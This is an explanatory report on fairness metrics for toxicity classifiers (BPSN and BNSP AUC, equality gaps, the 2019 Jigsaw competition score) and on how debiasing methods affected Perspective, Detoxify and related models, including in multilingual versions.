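Toxicity is less evenly distributed in real comments. In Civil Comments, 8% of comments are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. With those shares, pinned AUC would give the pairs that reveal false positives a weight of about 17% for men and 10% for gay or lesbian people. Dixon and colleagues' results for pinned AUC are still sound, because half of their template sentences for each identity term were toxic.

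### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

The same team, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, proposed reporting the parts separately in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They divided test comments into a subgroup, which mentions a given identity, and a background, which does not. In the names of their measures, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

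| Measure | Toxic comments used | Harmless comments used | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Those that mention the group | Those that mention the group | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Those that don't mention the group | Those that mention the group | Likely false positives for the group |
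| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Those that mention the group | Those that don't mention the group | Likely false negatives for the group |

Here is an invented example with twelve comments:

| | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Subgroup | 0.65, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.75 |

The BPSN AUC compares each toxic background comment with each harmless subgroup comment, which makes nine pairs. The toxic comments at 0.90 and 0.70 score higher than all three harmless ones. The toxic comment at 0.60 scores higher than the harmless ones at 0.30 and 0.20 but lower than the one at 0.65. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

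Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1.0 in this example, and overall AUC is 35/36, or 0.97. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the model flags one of the three harmless comments about the group and none of the other harmless comments. Raising the threshold above 0.65 would stop the model from flagging that comment, but it would then miss the toxic background comment that scores 0.60.

Unlike pinned AUC, these measures don't depend on the share of a group's comments that are toxic. Borkan and colleagues simulated a model that scored one group's comments much too high, and its BPSN AUC stayed at 0.76 when they made more of the group's comments toxic.

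### The average equality gap

A model can score a group's harmless comments higher than other harmless comments without ever placing them above toxic ones. BPSN AUC would then be perfect, so Borkan and colleagues added a measure that compares harmless comments only with other harmless comments, and toxic ones only with other toxic ones. For harmless comments it is:

negative average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a harmless background comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment)

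The positive average equality gap is the same calculation for toxic comments. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5. A value of zero means neither set tends to score higher, and a value above zero means comments about the group do. "Negative" in the name refers to harmless comments, so a negative average equality gap can be a positive number.

In the twelve-comment example, a harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless subgroup comment in two of nine pairs. The negative gap is therefore 1/2 − 2/9, or 0.28, and the positive gap is the same. Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as the area between a curve and a diagonal line, which averages the difference in error rates over all thresholds. As written, that formula gives the opposite sign, but their published results follow the version above.

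They tested the measures on simulated scores with known faults:

| Fault in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless comments overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
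| More spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

When the subgroup's scores are slightly too high, the gaps are large but the AUCs are almost perfect. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. A single threshold can still separate toxic from harmless comments for everyone, but a threshold set too low would flag far more of the subgroup's harmless comments. In the last row, the subgroup's scores have the same average as the background's but vary more, and none of the five measures detects this difference.

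### Two versions of Perspective on template sentences

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's original toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, with TOXICITY@6, the latest version at the time. For TOXICITY@6, Jigsaw added harmless text containing identity terms to the training data. The table lists some results on the template sentences from 2017.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
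|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Version 1 scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about another group in 57% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The share fell to 9% in version 6. Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 and BNSP AUC at least 0.94 for every term the researchers list, so the main problem was false positives.

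After Jigsaw's retraining, the gap for "gay" had hardly changed, and the gaps for "bisexual" and "black" had grown. The 0.47 gap for "gay" means that a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group in about 97% of pairs. The retraining had lowered the scores of most of these sentences below those of toxic sentences, but not to the level of other harmless sentences.

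The benefit of version 6 therefore depended on how a site used the scores. A site with a high threshold could expect fewer false positives, but a site that sorted comments by score would still rank harmless sentences containing "gay" as more toxic than nearly all other harmless sentences.

Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Perspective. They put six identity words into seven harmless and seven toxic templates. Perspective classified all the resulting sentences correctly, but its scores for harmless sentences with "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" were higher than the researchers expected.

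### Identity labels for real comments

Templates are short and artificial, and they cover only the words that researchers think of. To test models on real comments, Jigsaw had crowd workers label the identities mentioned in the Civil Comments dataset. The workers answered questions such as "What genders are mentioned in the comment?" and could choose several answers. This caught phrases that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

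Borkan and colleagues report that about 450,000 comments got these labels, and Vaidya and colleagues count 405,130 in the competition's training data. Jigsaw chose some of the comments using models trained on earlier labels, so that raters would often see comments that mention identities. The labeled comments are therefore not a random sample.

Each identity label, like the toxicity label, is the fraction of raters who chose it. *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a notebook that reproduces Kaggle's description of the data, includes a comment urging the "LGBT community" to stand strong. Its labels are 0.8 for gay or lesbian, 0.6 for bisexual and 0.3 for transgender. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the comment counts as being about gay, lesbian and bisexual people but not transgender people, even though "LGBT" includes them.

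Missing labels also put some comments about a group into its background. The code in Jigsaw's *Hands-on Tutorial* on these measures treats a comment without identity labels as if it mentioned no identity, and more than three quarters of the training comments have no such labels. This probably has little effect on the results, since mentions of any one group are rare.

The percentage of comments about each group that count as toxic also depends on how the comments are counted. Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of comments about gay or lesbian people are toxic, but Vaidya and colleagues report 19% for almost the same number of comments. The two teams may have differed in how they classified comments that exactly half the raters called toxic. Both found large differences between groups. In Vaidya and colleagues' count, 20% of comments about black people were toxic, compared with 6% of those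 about Christians.

### More bias in real comments

Both versions of Perspective did worse on the real comments than on the templates, and their results varied more from group to group. Scores were most biased towards toxicity for comments about black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people, and least biased for those about men, Christians and Asian people.

The result for black people shows why templates are not enough. Version 1 had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 for "black" on the templates, which would have suggested there was little to fix. Real comments discuss race in many more ways than a template such as "I am a black person, ask me anything", and some are hard to classify. Part of the drop on real comments may therefore come from difficult or noisy labels rather than bias in the model.

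Most of the improvement in version 6 was in comments under 100 characters. In version 1, the scores of short, harmless comments about gay or lesbian people overlapped almost entirely with the scores of toxic comments. Version 6 gave these harmless comments lower scores, though bias remained. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less, and Conversation AI described the results on real data as "mixed" in its slides.

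The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added text, because Jigsaw may have changed other things between the two versions. But the pattern of gains suggests that the text contributed to them. The measures improved most for short comments, where the training data was most unbalanced and Jigsaw had added the most text. They did not improve for black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. The small change in longer comments could mean that the added text did not work on them, or that they had less bias to remove.

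Other models also tend to produce false positives on these comments. *MAFIA* reports that a BERT-based classifier without debiasing averaged a BPSN AUC of 0.86 and a BNSP AUC of 0.92.

### The 2019 competition score

A full set of results has five numbers for every group, which is too many for ranking thousands of entries. Borkan and colleagues cautioned that any single measure is likely to hide important information, but Kaggle needed one. Jigsaw therefore combined overall AUC with a summary of each of the three bias AUCs:

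score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(Subgroup AUC) + 0.25 × M(BPSN AUC) + 0.25 × M(BNSP AUC)

M is a power mean, a type of average, taken here over nine groups:

M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

Each *m* is one group's AUC. *MAFIA* and the grading code of MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of AI systems on Kaggle competitions, both confirm the power of −5 and the four equal weights. The nine groups are men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness.

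The power of −5 gives low values more influence than a plain average does. Suppose eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.80:

1. Raising 0.95 to the power −5 gives 1.292, and raising 0.80 to the same power gives 3.052.
2. The average over the nine groups is (8 × 1.292 + 3.052) / 9, or 1.488.
3. Raising 1.488 to the power −1/5 gives 0.924.

The plain average would be 0.933. Raising the worst group's score from 0.80 to 0.85 would increase the power mean by 0.011, while raising one of the others from 0.95 to 1.00 would increase it by only 0.004.

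Even so, a large gap for one group may barely change the final score, because each power mean counts for only a quarter of it. If all nine groups had a BPSN AUC of 0.95, the power mean would be 0.95. If one group's AUC were 0.80 instead, the power mean would fall by 0.026 and the final score by less than 0.007. That is under 0.7 points on the scale used for Detoxify, where the unbiased model scores 93.74. The final score could fall by the same amount if the model were slightly weaker for every group.

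Two models with nearly the same overall AUC can differ much more in their group results. Vaidya and colleagues trained two neural networks of different designs, with overall AUCs of 0.9635 and 0.9637. The power means of their Subgroup AUCs were 0.9212 and 0.9319, a difference about fifty times as large.

Small groups make the score less certain. The test set has 5,155 comments about women but only 511 about psychiatric or mental illness. If about 14% of those 511 are toxic, as in Vaidya and colleagues' count of the training data, Subgroup AUC for that group depends on roughly 70 toxic comments. An AUC of 0.90 would then have a margin of error of about 0.04 or 0.05. Because the power mean gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring group, an unlucky sample for one small group can noticeably change the mean.

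Later papers use the same measures on other data. *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of posts for training hate speech detectors, uses the three power means with ten groups, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) also reports them. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applies them to language models compressed to save memory. The results are not comparable between datasets because each power mean depends on which groups it includes.

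Scores on the same dataset can differ too. MLE-bench's code converts every prediction to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 before calculating the AUCs. In the twelve-comment example, this would lower BPSN AUC from 0.89 to 0.83, because the harmless comment at 0.65 would tie with the toxic ones at 0.90 and 0.70. MLE-bench scores therefore aren't comparable with scores that use the original predictions.

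### Problems these measures can miss

#### Error rates at a chosen threshold

The AUCs and gaps do not give the error rates at any particular threshold. For example, a model might score every toxic comment above 0.8, a group's harmless comments between 0.55 and 0.60, and all other harmless comments below 0.3. All three bias AUCs would be 1.0. At a threshold of 0.7 the model would make no errors, but at 0.5 it would flag every harmless comment about the group and no other harmless comments.

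The negative gap would be 0.5, the largest possible value, at both thresholds. It would show a difference, but not whether that difference affects anyone, so sites also need to measure each group's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold they use. Borkan and colleagues left it to later work to determine how to choose a threshold that minimises bias.

#### Calibration

Like ordinary AUC, all these measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't show whether a given score means the same probability of toxicity for every group.

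When groups differ in their share of toxic comments, equal score distributions prevent a score from indicating the same chance of toxicity for each group. Suppose that toxic comments about gay or lesbian people get the same spread of scores as other toxic comments, and that the same is true of harmless comments. Both gaps in score distribution are then zero. But in Borkan and colleagues' data, 28% of comments about gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8% of comments overall, so their odds of being toxic are about 4.5 times as high before looking at the score. The same multiplier applies at every score. If half of all comments with a certain score are toxic, about 82% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people would be.

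A model whose scores matched the true probabilities for both sets of comments would therefore have gaps, unless it separated toxic from harmless comments perfectly. A gap is not always an error to fix, so researchers have to decide which kind of equality matters for their purpose.

#### Groups that nobody measured

Raters could choose from 24 identity labels, but the competition score covered only groups with more than 500 test comments. That left out 15 labels, including transgender, bisexual, Asian, Latino, Hindu and atheist. If a model got worse on comments that mention transgender people, its score would fall only through a tiny change in overall AUC. Yet 21% of those comments are toxic, well above the average.

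TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* also warns that a model may look fair for each racial group overall but not for a particular combination of race and gender. The competition would not detect this problem in a model that handled comments about women and comments about black people well but misjudged comments about black women.

#### Biased labels

The measures treat the raters' labels as correct, so a model can look unbiased when the raters share its bias. Suppose the raters had mistakenly labeled the harmless comment that scored 0.65 in the earlier example as toxic. It would no longer count as harmless, so all six remaining pairs would be in the right order and BPSN AUC would rise from 0.89 to 1.0.

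Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that they make a significant assumption in treating the labels as reliable. They tried to reduce labeling errors by using many raters per comment, which helps with random mistakes but not with a prejudice that most raters share. Template sentences avoid this problem because researchers write them to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless. Using both kinds of test is therefore safer than using only one, though neither would reveal a shared prejudice about the more ambiguous comments that people actually write.

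## What did Detoxify's unbiased model and other debiasing methods change?

Detoxify's unbiased model matches raters' judgements of news comments much better than the original model does. Much of that improvement probably comes from training on news comments, and the published tests don't show how much of it reflects reduced identity bias. Experiments with other models show that debiasing can reduce false positives for groups such as gay people and Muslims, but some methods also make the model miss more abuse or become more confident in its remaining mistakes.

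### How Unitary trained the unbiased model

Unitary fine-tuned RoBERTa on Civil Comments, using the identity labels available for some of the comments. According to Unitary's account of the first version, the model learned to predict both how toxic a comment is and which groups it mentions. Hanu and Thewlis list the same nine groups that the competition score uses.

The package leaves these identity predictions out of its output. According to a reply in the project's GitHub discussion *Unbiased model not returning identity labels*, this is because they are mainly meant for debiasing during training.

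Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Unitary modelled its loss on the second-placed entry in the 2019 competition and combined two parts:

- **Toxicity loss** measures errors in the toxicity predictions, with more weight on comments that have identity labels.
- **Identity loss** measures errors in predicting which groups a comment mentions.

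The extra weight partly makes up for the shortage of harmless comments about some groups by making each one count more. But it also applies to toxic comments about those groups, so it encourages the network to avoid both false positives and missed abuse.

Unitary added the identity loss so that the network would learn to distinguish mentions of identity from toxicity. The loss doesn't prevent the bias by itself, because a network that has detected the word "gay" can still use it to raise the toxicity score.

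In September 2021, Unitary replaced the model with one trained on both Civil Comments and the Wikipedia comments from the 2018 competition. The change log has no information on whether the new version kept the same loss.

### Does predicting identities reduce bias?

Vaidya and colleagues tested a similar combination on Civil Comments in 2019, using an older kind of network that reads a comment word by word. Their loss for one comment was:

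loss = β × (0.6 × toxicity loss + 0.4 × sum of the nine identity losses)

The weight β was 3 for harmless comments that mention an identity and 1 for all others. For a harmless comment, the unweighted toxicity loss is −ln(1 − score), so a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 1.61. If the comment mentions an identity, the loss triples to 4.83. A harmless comment that doesn't mention an identity would need a score of about 0.992 to have the same loss.

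Most comments had no identity labels, so the researchers trained a separate network on those that did and used it to label the rest.

The network with the identity task had a power mean of Subgroup AUCs of 0.9407, compared with 0.9325 for the best network without it. BPSN AUC, where a low score indicates false positives, rose by about 5% to 7% for comments about gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people. A larger share of the comments the network flagged were toxic (88%, up from 84%), and it also found more of the toxic comments (59%, up from 53%), so it didn't reduce false positives simply by flagging fewer comments.

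Another version predicted types of toxicity, such as threats and insults, instead of identities. Its power mean was 0.9317, no better than single-task networks achieved, so adding a second task doesn't always help. But the researchers didn't test the identity task and the tripled weight separately, so either could have produced the gain. The same ambiguity applies to Unitary's model, which also combines identity prediction with extra weight.

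### What a score of 93.74 shows

The first unbiased model scored 93.64 on the competition metric, the retrained one 93.74, and the winning ensemble 94.73. Unitary's documentation gives only these totals, not the four scores they combine (overall AUC and the three bias averages), and a total can rise without any reduction in bias.

Each part counts for a quarter of the score, so the retraining's gain of 0.10 points could come from a rise of 0.4 points in the BPSN part alone or 0.1 points in every part. Similarly, the winning ensemble's lead of 0.99 points could come from scoring about four points higher on BPSN AUC alone or about one point higher on every part.

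Even the separate parts might not answer the question, because the bias AUCs tend to rise when a model becomes more accurate overall. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, trained BERT-based models on about 925,000 Civil Comments. They kept the human labels for only 5% of the comments, used labels from other neural networks for the rest, and compared several ways of training on the mix.

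The methods with the highest overall AUC also had the highest Subgroup and BPSN AUCs. But for every method, a harmless comment about an identity group scored higher than another harmless comment roughly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a model without this bias. The better BPSN AUCs may therefore have come from better toxicity detection, without any reduction in the inflated scores for harmless comments about identity groups.

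Unitary's documentation doesn't include the original model's score on the same metric, which would be the most useful comparison. An ordinary BERT model trained without debiasing is a rough substitute. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) trained one on 360,975 Civil Comments and published its AUCs for the nine groups in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*. Putting their figures into the competition formula gives about 93.4.

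A model with no debiasing and a fifth of the training data appears to score within about 0.4 points of Detoxify's unbiased model, which scored 93.74. The two models were tested on different comments, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. Detoxify's score is therefore weak evidence that Unitary's debiasing worked.

### The original and unbiased models on the same comments

The largest direct comparison is in Yue and Vance (2026), *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of whether language models can replace Perspective in research. They ran both Detoxify models on 1.25 million Civil Comments, 7.6% of which raters had called toxic. They first used a threshold of 0.6 for both models, then set a separate threshold for each so that it flagged 7.6% of the comments.

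| Model | Threshold | Comments flagged | Toxic comments caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 3.8% | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| Unbiased | 0.6 | 7.0% | 69.5% | 1.8% |
| Original | Set to flag 7.6% | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% |
| Unbiased | Set to flag 7.6% | 7.6% | 73.2% | 2.2% |

When each model flags 7.6% of comments, the original flags about 44,000 harmless ones and the unbiased model about 25,000. At a threshold of 0.6, however, the unbiased model flags about 7,000 more harmless comments than the original, because it gives more comments high scores. A site that switched to the unbiased model without changing its threshold would catch twice as much abuse but also flag more harmless comments.

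This test favours the unbiased model. The comments come from the competition's training file, so Unitary had probably trained that model on most of them and their labels. It had trained the original model only on Wikipedia comments.

Another RoBERTa classifier in the study, from the developer s-nlp, was also trained partly on Civil Comments. When set to flag 7.6% of comments, it caught 73.1% of the toxic ones and had a false positive rate of 2.2%, almost identical to the results for Detoxify's unbiased model. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the training data rather than from anything specific to Unitary's method. Yue and Vance don't break the rates down by identity group, so their results can't show whether false positives fell more for harmless comments about gay people, for example, than for other harmless comments.

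#### A test on 300 texts

Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, compared both Detoxify models and Perspective on 100 texts from each of three datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts labelled for offensiveness and the stereotypes they imply. They counted a text as offensive if it scored at least 0.5. The table shows how often each tool agreed with the dataset's labels, and how often a tool would agree if it always gave the more common label.

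| Dataset | Original | Unbiased | Perspective | Always the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 92% | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| HateXplain | 61% | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| SBIC | 56% | 54% | 60% | 60% |

On HateXplain and SBIC, none of the tools did meaningfully better than giving every text the same label. The unbiased model beat the original only on Civil Comments, the source of its training data, where it labelled five more texts correctly. Even if it corrected five of the original's mistakes and made no new ones, two equally good models would differ that much by chance about 6% of the time. Only nine of the 100 Civil Comments texts were offensive, so the sample also provides little evidence about how often the models miss abuse.

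The study mainly examined how labels change with the instructions. Under a strict rule, the researchers marked a text as offensive if it contained any word they considered offensive, whatever its meaning in context. On SBIC, this raised the models' agreement with the researchers' labels to 83% for both Detoxify models and 75% for Perspective. So the unbiased model seems to depend on offensive vocabulary about as much as the original.

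Unitary warns that swear words and insults are likely to produce a high score even in the unbiased model. Other text can also score high, such as "Women are not as smart as men," for which Unitary reports a score of 91.41%.

Arhin and colleagues don't report error rates by group. Running both models on template sentences would test identity bias directly. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) used templates from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. Every model in the study, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored sentences as more hateful when they mentioned gay people, black people or Muslims, and as less hateful when they mentioned women or disabled people. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 handled identity terms better than the smaller one, but identity bias clearly persisted after the first generation of toxicity models.

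### Removing comments about identity groups

If a model learns identity bias from comments about identity groups, removing those comments from its training data might reduce the bias. Bikkanur and Zorian trained a second BERT model on as many comments as their ordinary one, but used only comments whose labels showed little or no sign of an identity. Some comments about identity groups probably remained, because most Civil Comments have no identity labels.

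| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC, ordinary training | BPSN AUC, identity comments removed | BNSP AUC, ordinary training | BNSP AUC, identity comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.87 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.927 |
| Black people | 0.85 | 0.913 | 0.977 | 0.955 |
| Muslims | 0.88 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.938 |
| Women | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Removing the comments raised BPSN AUC for most groups, which means fewer harmless comments about them outscored toxic comments about other subjects. But it lowered BNSP AUC, so the model was more likely to miss attacks on the same groups. The model also became worse at separating toxic from harmless comments about gay or lesbian people, and its Subgroup AUC for them fell from 0.861 to 0.817. The remaining training data contained few attacks on these groups and few ordinary discussions of them, so the model tended to score both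 as harmless.

In Steed and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa kept nearly the same pattern of bias across identity terms after a similar removal. The two results are compatible because scores can fall for every group while the same groups remain the worst affected.

This trade-off would hardly change the competition score. By the same rough calculation as before, the model trained without identity comments would score about 93.6, compared with 93.4 for the ordinary one. A site that adopted it for its higher score would wrongly flag gay users less often but let through more abuse of them.

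### Making the model use more context

Removing comments leaves a model with fewer examples of how context changes the meaning of a word like "gay". Other researchers have tried to make the model use that context more.

*SS-BERT* (2021) combines identity terms with subjectivity, the degree to which a text expresses opinion or feeling. Among comments with identity terms, those a classifier wrongly flagged were less subjective than those it rightly flagged. For example, "I am a gay man" is a plain statement, while most attacks express an opinion. The pattern didn't hold consistently for comments without identity terms, so subjectivity is useful mainly when a comment contains these terms, which are the words most likely to mislead the model. The analysis covered only the groups named in a list of 25 identity terms.

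Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues avoid such lists in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) by changing how BERT uses every word. Each of BERT's layers updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from the other words in the text. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each word contributes. If nearly all the weight for "gay" falls on "gay" itself, the surrounding words can barely affect how BERT interprets it.

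The researchers measure how widely a word spreads its attention with entropy:

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weight given to word *j*. In a four-word text, a word's attention has an entropy of 1.39 if it gives all four words a weight of 0.25, but 0.17 if it gives itself 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. During training, the method subtracts a multiple of each layer's average entropy from the loss, so spreading attention more widely lowers the loss.

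They tested it on tweets labelled for misogyny and measured bias with template sentences containing 12 words for women. They also tested an earlier method that reduces the influence of words on a list, first with the full list and then with some terms missing. F1 in the table combines the share of hateful tweets that the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Training method | BPSN AUC on templates | F1 for hateful tweets |
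|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| Full list of identity terms | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| List with terms missing | 67.4 | 43.7 |
| Wider attention, no list | 75.2 | 70.8 |

With a full list of terms, the older method reduced bias slightly more than attention regularisation did, but it made the classifier much worse at finding misogyny. It lost nearly all of its benefit when terms were missing from the list. The main weakness of fixed lists is that somebody has to predict which words the model will be biased on, and it stays biased on any they miss.

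Attention regularisation worked less well on other datasets. On Italian tweets, BPSN AUC rose only from 47.5 to 48.7, still no better than guessing. On a set of English hate speech tweets, it rose from 67.1 to 71.3. The training sets had only about 4,000 to 5,000 tweets, far fewer than Civil Comments, and the researchers didn't test the method on Jigsaw's comments. The method is a promising way to avoid word lists, but it may not improve Detoxify by as much.

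Changing the word vectors that an older network starts from has little effect on bias. In *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021), models trained on Civil Comments were slightly less biased for eight of nine groups with fastText vectors than with GloVe. With either set of vectors, comments about black and gay people were the worst affected.

### Better rankings with worse errors

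Most of these studies measure how well a model ranks comments by toxicity. A moderator also needs to know how many errors the model makes at a particular threshold and whether its confident scores are reliable. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested ranking, threshold errors and the reliability of confident scores on 200,000 Civil Comments with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

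Surana divided the comments into groups by the identity they mention and whether they are toxic, then compared three ways of training:

- **Ordinary training** gives every comment the same weight.
- **Reweighting** gives comments from small groups more weight, up to 50 times the normal amount, so that each group counts about equally.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps adjusting the weights during training to favour whichever groups the model is handling worst.

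To measure calibration, Surana sorted the predictions into 15 bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share of comments that were toxic. If comments in a band score 0.8 on average and 60% of them are toxic, the error in that band is 0.2. The calibration gap is a group's average error minus the average error for comments that mention no identity. The error gap is the same difference for wrong decisions, both false positives and false negatives, at a threshold of 0.5.

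| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | Calibration gap, ordinary | Calibration gap, reweighted | Error gap, ordinary | Error gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 19.9 points | 21.7 points |
| Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 16.7 points | 22.8 points |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.061 | 0.092 | 9.3 points | 6.9 points |
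| Gay or lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.087 | 0.153 | 16.5 points | 12.6 points |

Reweighting improved BPSN AUC for every group, but the model made even more wrong decisions on comments about white and black people relative to other comments. Its scores also became less trustworthy for all four groups. Measuring only BPSN AUC would have missed both problems.

Small samples may explain part of the calibration gap under ordinary training. The test set had only 129 comments about gay or lesbian people and 146 about black people, and dividing so few comments into 15 bands would create some differences by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the large increases after reweighting, because both models scored the same comments.

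#### Fewer high scores, but more extreme ones

Reweighting cut the average score of harmless comments about gay or lesbian people from 0.167 to 0.076. But 6.4% of these comments now scored above 0.9, whereas none had before. The published percentages imply that this was about six comments out of 94, too few for a precise rate.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with harmless comments about white people. The share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, or from about one comment to 19. For example, the score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A likely reason is that training gave a few rare comments up to 50 times the normal weight, which made the model overconfident.

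A site that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore wrongly remove more harmless comments about these groups after reweighting, even though most such comments now score lower. Reweighting could still be worthwhile for a site that uses the scores to decide what moderators read first, because the lower scores would matter more there.

#### The cost in accuracy

Giving the groups roughly equal weight also lowered the model's overall AUC, from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and to 0.928 with Group DRO. Reweighting cut BNSP AUC for comments about white people from 0.948 to 0.830, so the model became much more likely to rank attacks on them below harmless comments on other subjects.

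Group DRO nearly eliminated the calibration gaps, but mainly by making the scores unreliable for all groups. The calibration error for comments that mention no identity rose from 0.010 to 0.118. It fell only for comments about Jewish people, from 0.144 to 0.129, and rose for the other seven groups.

#### Leaving doubtful comments to people

With abstention, the model leaves the comments it is least confident about to human moderators. Under ordinary training, setting aside the least confident 30% of predictions reduced the error rate from 5.35% overall to 0.75% on the rest. The error gap for comments about Muslims shrank from 9.3 to 3.7 points, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points because the model was confident in many of its mistakes there and didn't pass them to a moderator.

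Abstention helped less after reweighting. After Group DRO, the error rate rose as the model set more comments aside. Training methods that improve the ranking can therefore weaken abstention, a safeguard that many sites would want to use with them.

Surana also tried choosing a separate threshold for each group. The error gap barely changed for comments about white people, from 19.9 to 19.7 points. For comments about Muslims, it grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Changing a threshold can correct scores that are all somewhat too high, but it can't separate a harmless comment scoring 0.99 from a toxic comment with the same score.

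Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two debiasing methods. That judgment is reasonable for ranking comments, but the results don't support using reweighting to remove comments automatically. The results also come from a single small type of model and may not carry over to other kinds of text. On HateXplain's social media posts, the ordinary model's AUC dropped from 0.940 to 0.564, only slightly better than guessing.

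## How well do the multilingual versions work, and are they biased in other languages?

Detoxify's multilingual model and Perspective usually rank toxic comments above harmless ones in the languages they support, but less reliably than in English. Scores can also be higher in one language than in another, so a threshold chosen for English may flag far too many comments or far too few in other languages. In several languages, as in English, harmless mentions of some groups raise the score. Choosing a separate threshold for each language can correct for the shifted scores, but it can't make a model more accurate or less biased.

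### How Detoxify learned six more languages

Entrants in the 2020 Kaggle contest needed a network that could apply what it learned from labelled English comments to comments in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish. Unitary chose XLM-RoBERTa, which Facebook had pre-trained on text in about 100 languages. A network trained this way tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language, so training it on English examples also helps it classify comments in other languages.

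Many entrants also machine-translated the English comments and kept the original labels. Unitary did this too, using translations available on Kaggle. Its first multilingual model scored an AUC of 89.71 on the contest's test comments. In October 2021, Unitary replaced it with a model also trained on translated Civil Comments, which scored 92.11.

Hanu and Thewlis say Unitary also trained the new model to minimise bias, but they report only its AUC for toxicity. The extra comments probably account for most of the 2.4-point gain, since reducing identity bias barely affects overall AUC. The gain therefore doesn't show whether bias fell in any language.

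| Language | Test comments | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 8,494 | 89.18 |
| French | 10,920 | 89.61 |
| Russian | 10,948 | 89.81 |
| Portuguese | 11,012 | 91.00 |
| Spanish | 8,438 | 92.74 |
| Turkish | 14,000 | 97.19 |

Turkish raises the overall result considerably. The other five languages average 90.5, and Turkish has the most test comments. The model may not be better at Turkish than at Italian, because AUC also depends on how blatant the toxic comments in each test are.

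#### What translated comments can lose

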